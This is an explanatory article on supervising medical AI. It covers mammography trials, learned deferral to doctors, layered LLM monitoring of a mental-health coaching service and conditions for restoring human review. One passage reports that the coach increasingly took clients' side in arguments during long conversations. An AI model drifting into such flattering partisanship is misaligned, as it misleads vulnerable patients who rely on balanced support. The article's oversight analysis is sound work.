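At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial is not evidence that AI can read them alone. Gommers said that the trial "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The AI selected which mammograms got a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Selecting mammograms reduced radiologists' workload, but the trial can't show how much each task contributed to the extra cancers found. Radiologists in the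 AI group found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), a type that is hard to see on a mammogram. This difference could be due to chance, but programmes that adopt the method should watch for it.

The same approach can help decide who gets an expensive scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that used AI to score women whose mammograms looked clear and select the highest-scoring 6.9%. It then randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to an MRI scan or no scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, in results announced in December 2026, the women who had the scan had less than one-fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not. The trial shows that the scan helped the women the AI selected, but researchers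 would also have to scan women with lower scores to find out how much the selection mattered.

### AI that learns when to defer

MASAI used a fixed rule that sent every case with a score of 10 to a second reader. An alternative is to learn from past cases whether the AI or the doctor is more likely to be right. Google researchers published an early version for medical images, called CoDoC, in 2023. It was trained on old cases for which the diagnostic AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis were all known. For a new case, it uses the AI's score, not the image, to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or defer to a doctor.

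Suppose that on past mammograms with very low scores, the AI was right 99.5% of the time and doctors 98%. On those with middling scores, the AI was right 70% of the time and doctors 85%. The system would let the AI decide the first group and send the second to a doctor. If there were a third group on which the AI was right 70% of the time and doctors only 65%, the system would leave those cases to the AI despite its low confidence. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would send them to a doctor and make the results slightly worse.

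In a test on stored British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% compared with the usual reading, without missing more cancers. No patient's care depended on the result. The doctors had read those mammograms without expecting to see only difficult cases, and people may read differently when every case is hard.

LLMs are harder to fit into this scheme because a conversation doesn't end in one reliable score, and AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Newer designs use additional models to choose which cases a person sees. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a cheap model sorts the cases, a better one screens them for problems, and the most capable one examines those that look doubtful. A doctor sees only the cases that remain unresolved or are highly dangerous. This would spare doctors many false alarms, but each layer adds another chance of wrongly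 clearing a case. If three models each passed 95% of the dangerous cases on to the next stage, only about 86% would reach the doctor.

### Monitoring 350,000 coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, a mental health company, has used additional models in this way. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes 352,649 conversations over about ten months between therapy patients and the company's AI coach. The coach helps people practise skills between appointments and is not allowed to diagnose them, so the study is about supervising an AI system, not about the accuracy of AI diagnosis.

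Scult and colleagues reject per-case review because it asks people to watch for rare failures. They cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to do this for more than 30 minutes. They use three layers of oversight instead:

- Before launch, psychologists set the coach's limits and test it on simulated conversations, including one in which a client gradually reveals that they are taking too much of a prescribed drug.
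- During each conversation, a second LLM checks every message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If the danger seems serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.
- Afterwards, another LLM scores every conversation. Clinicians read a selection that favours safety alerts, low scores and unusually long conversations, along with a random sample of those with no warning signs.

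Clinicians rated a conversation as poor about four times as often when the LLM had flagged it. They also found that the safety model was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's threshold. They noticed that in long conversations the coach increasingly took the client's side in arguments with other people, so the company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach was given.

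Flags can miss most of the poor conversations even when flagged conversations are four times as likely to be poor. Suppose the LLM flags 50 of every 1,000 conversations, and 20% of those are poor, compared with 5% of the rest. Clinicians who read every flagged conversation would find 10 poor ones and leave about 48 among the 950 unflagged ones. The random sample is essential because it is the only way to learn what the flags miss. An autonomous diagnostic service would also need a random sample, taken from the cases where its AI was most confident.

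The study shows that a few clinicians can find and correct patterns across far more conversations than they could read. It doesn't compare this arrangement with reviewing every case or reviewing none, so it can't show that clients were safer. Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, and another advises it.

### When review should come back

Evidence that justified withdrawing human review can go out of date. Before review is withdrawn, a regulator should agree with the company on the conditions for restoring it, because afterwards the company will have an interest in calling every problem minor.

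| What has changed | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to bring back |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Doctors reviewed the decisions of a different version | A rerun of stored cases, then per-case review of a new batch |
| The service takes a new group of patients or uses new equipment | The AI may be less accurate with them | Per-case review for the new group or equipment |
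| An audit finds more errors than expected | The patients or their illnesses may have changed | Per-case review until someone finds the cause |
| A patient comes to serious harm | Other patients may have had the same error | Per-case review of similar cases everywhere, and a search of past ones |

Updates are the most predictable of these. The health law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes its product after approval without the scrutiny the first version received, TechTarget reports. An update can also improve some results and not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography system. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. If only scans with the top score got a second reader, the update would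 have halved the number of these cancers seen by a single reader. But the share with a top score stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists miss at screening, so a hospital would have been wrong to assume that the update helped with those too.

Rerunning stored cases is a quick first check on a new version. If a company has 3,000 old cases and the new version changes the answer in 2%, doctors need to review only those 60 to see whether the changes are improvements. This works well for X-rays but less well for an AI system that interviews patients, because the new version might have asked different questions, and nobody knows what the patients would have answered. Such a system needs new supervised cases after any major update, and earlier cases no longer count toward the required sample size.

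New patients and equipment can have the same effect as a new model. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian company that sells AI for radiology, said that MASAI's results came from a well-organised Swedish programme with standardised machines and experienced radiologists. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that he told the news agency PTI that image quality in India varies dramatically between a leading hospital in Mumbai and a district hospital in rural Bihar, and that an AI system would need testing on the equipment hospitals there have.

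Accuracy can also decline without anyone deliberately changing anything, which engineers call drift. A new virus may make a cough mean something different from what it meant in the AI's training data, or patients may learn which answers get them a prescription. A regulator can decide in advance how many errors should bring back full human review. Suppose a system normally errs in 1% of cases and auditors check 100 cases a month, so they should expect one error. If four or more errors in a month restored full review, chance alone would trigger it about once every four or five years. If the error rate rose to 5%, there would be a 74% chance of triggering it in the first month. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

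Someone must be responsible for monitoring these numbers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the people who correct individual decisions from those who watch for patterns over weeks and those who enforce the rules. In their brain-scan example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a clinical safety officer looks for drift.

For slow diseases, auditing recent decisions will not be enough. The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because Sweden registers cancer diagnoses and they waited two years. A service that clears people of possible cancer should arrange a link to registries or hospital records before it starts, since the patients it wrongly clears will usually be diagnosed elsewhere.

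Bringing review back also requires enough doctors. If a service makes 10,000 diagnoses a week and each review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 500 hours a week, or about 13 full-time doctors. No company will keep that many on standby. Until the problem is solved, a licence could require the service to accept only as many patients as its available doctors can handle and to send the rest elsewhere. In a county with no other clinic, some of those patients would have to wait, so the regulator should first limit the service's use for medical conditions where a wrong diagnosis would do more harm than the wait.
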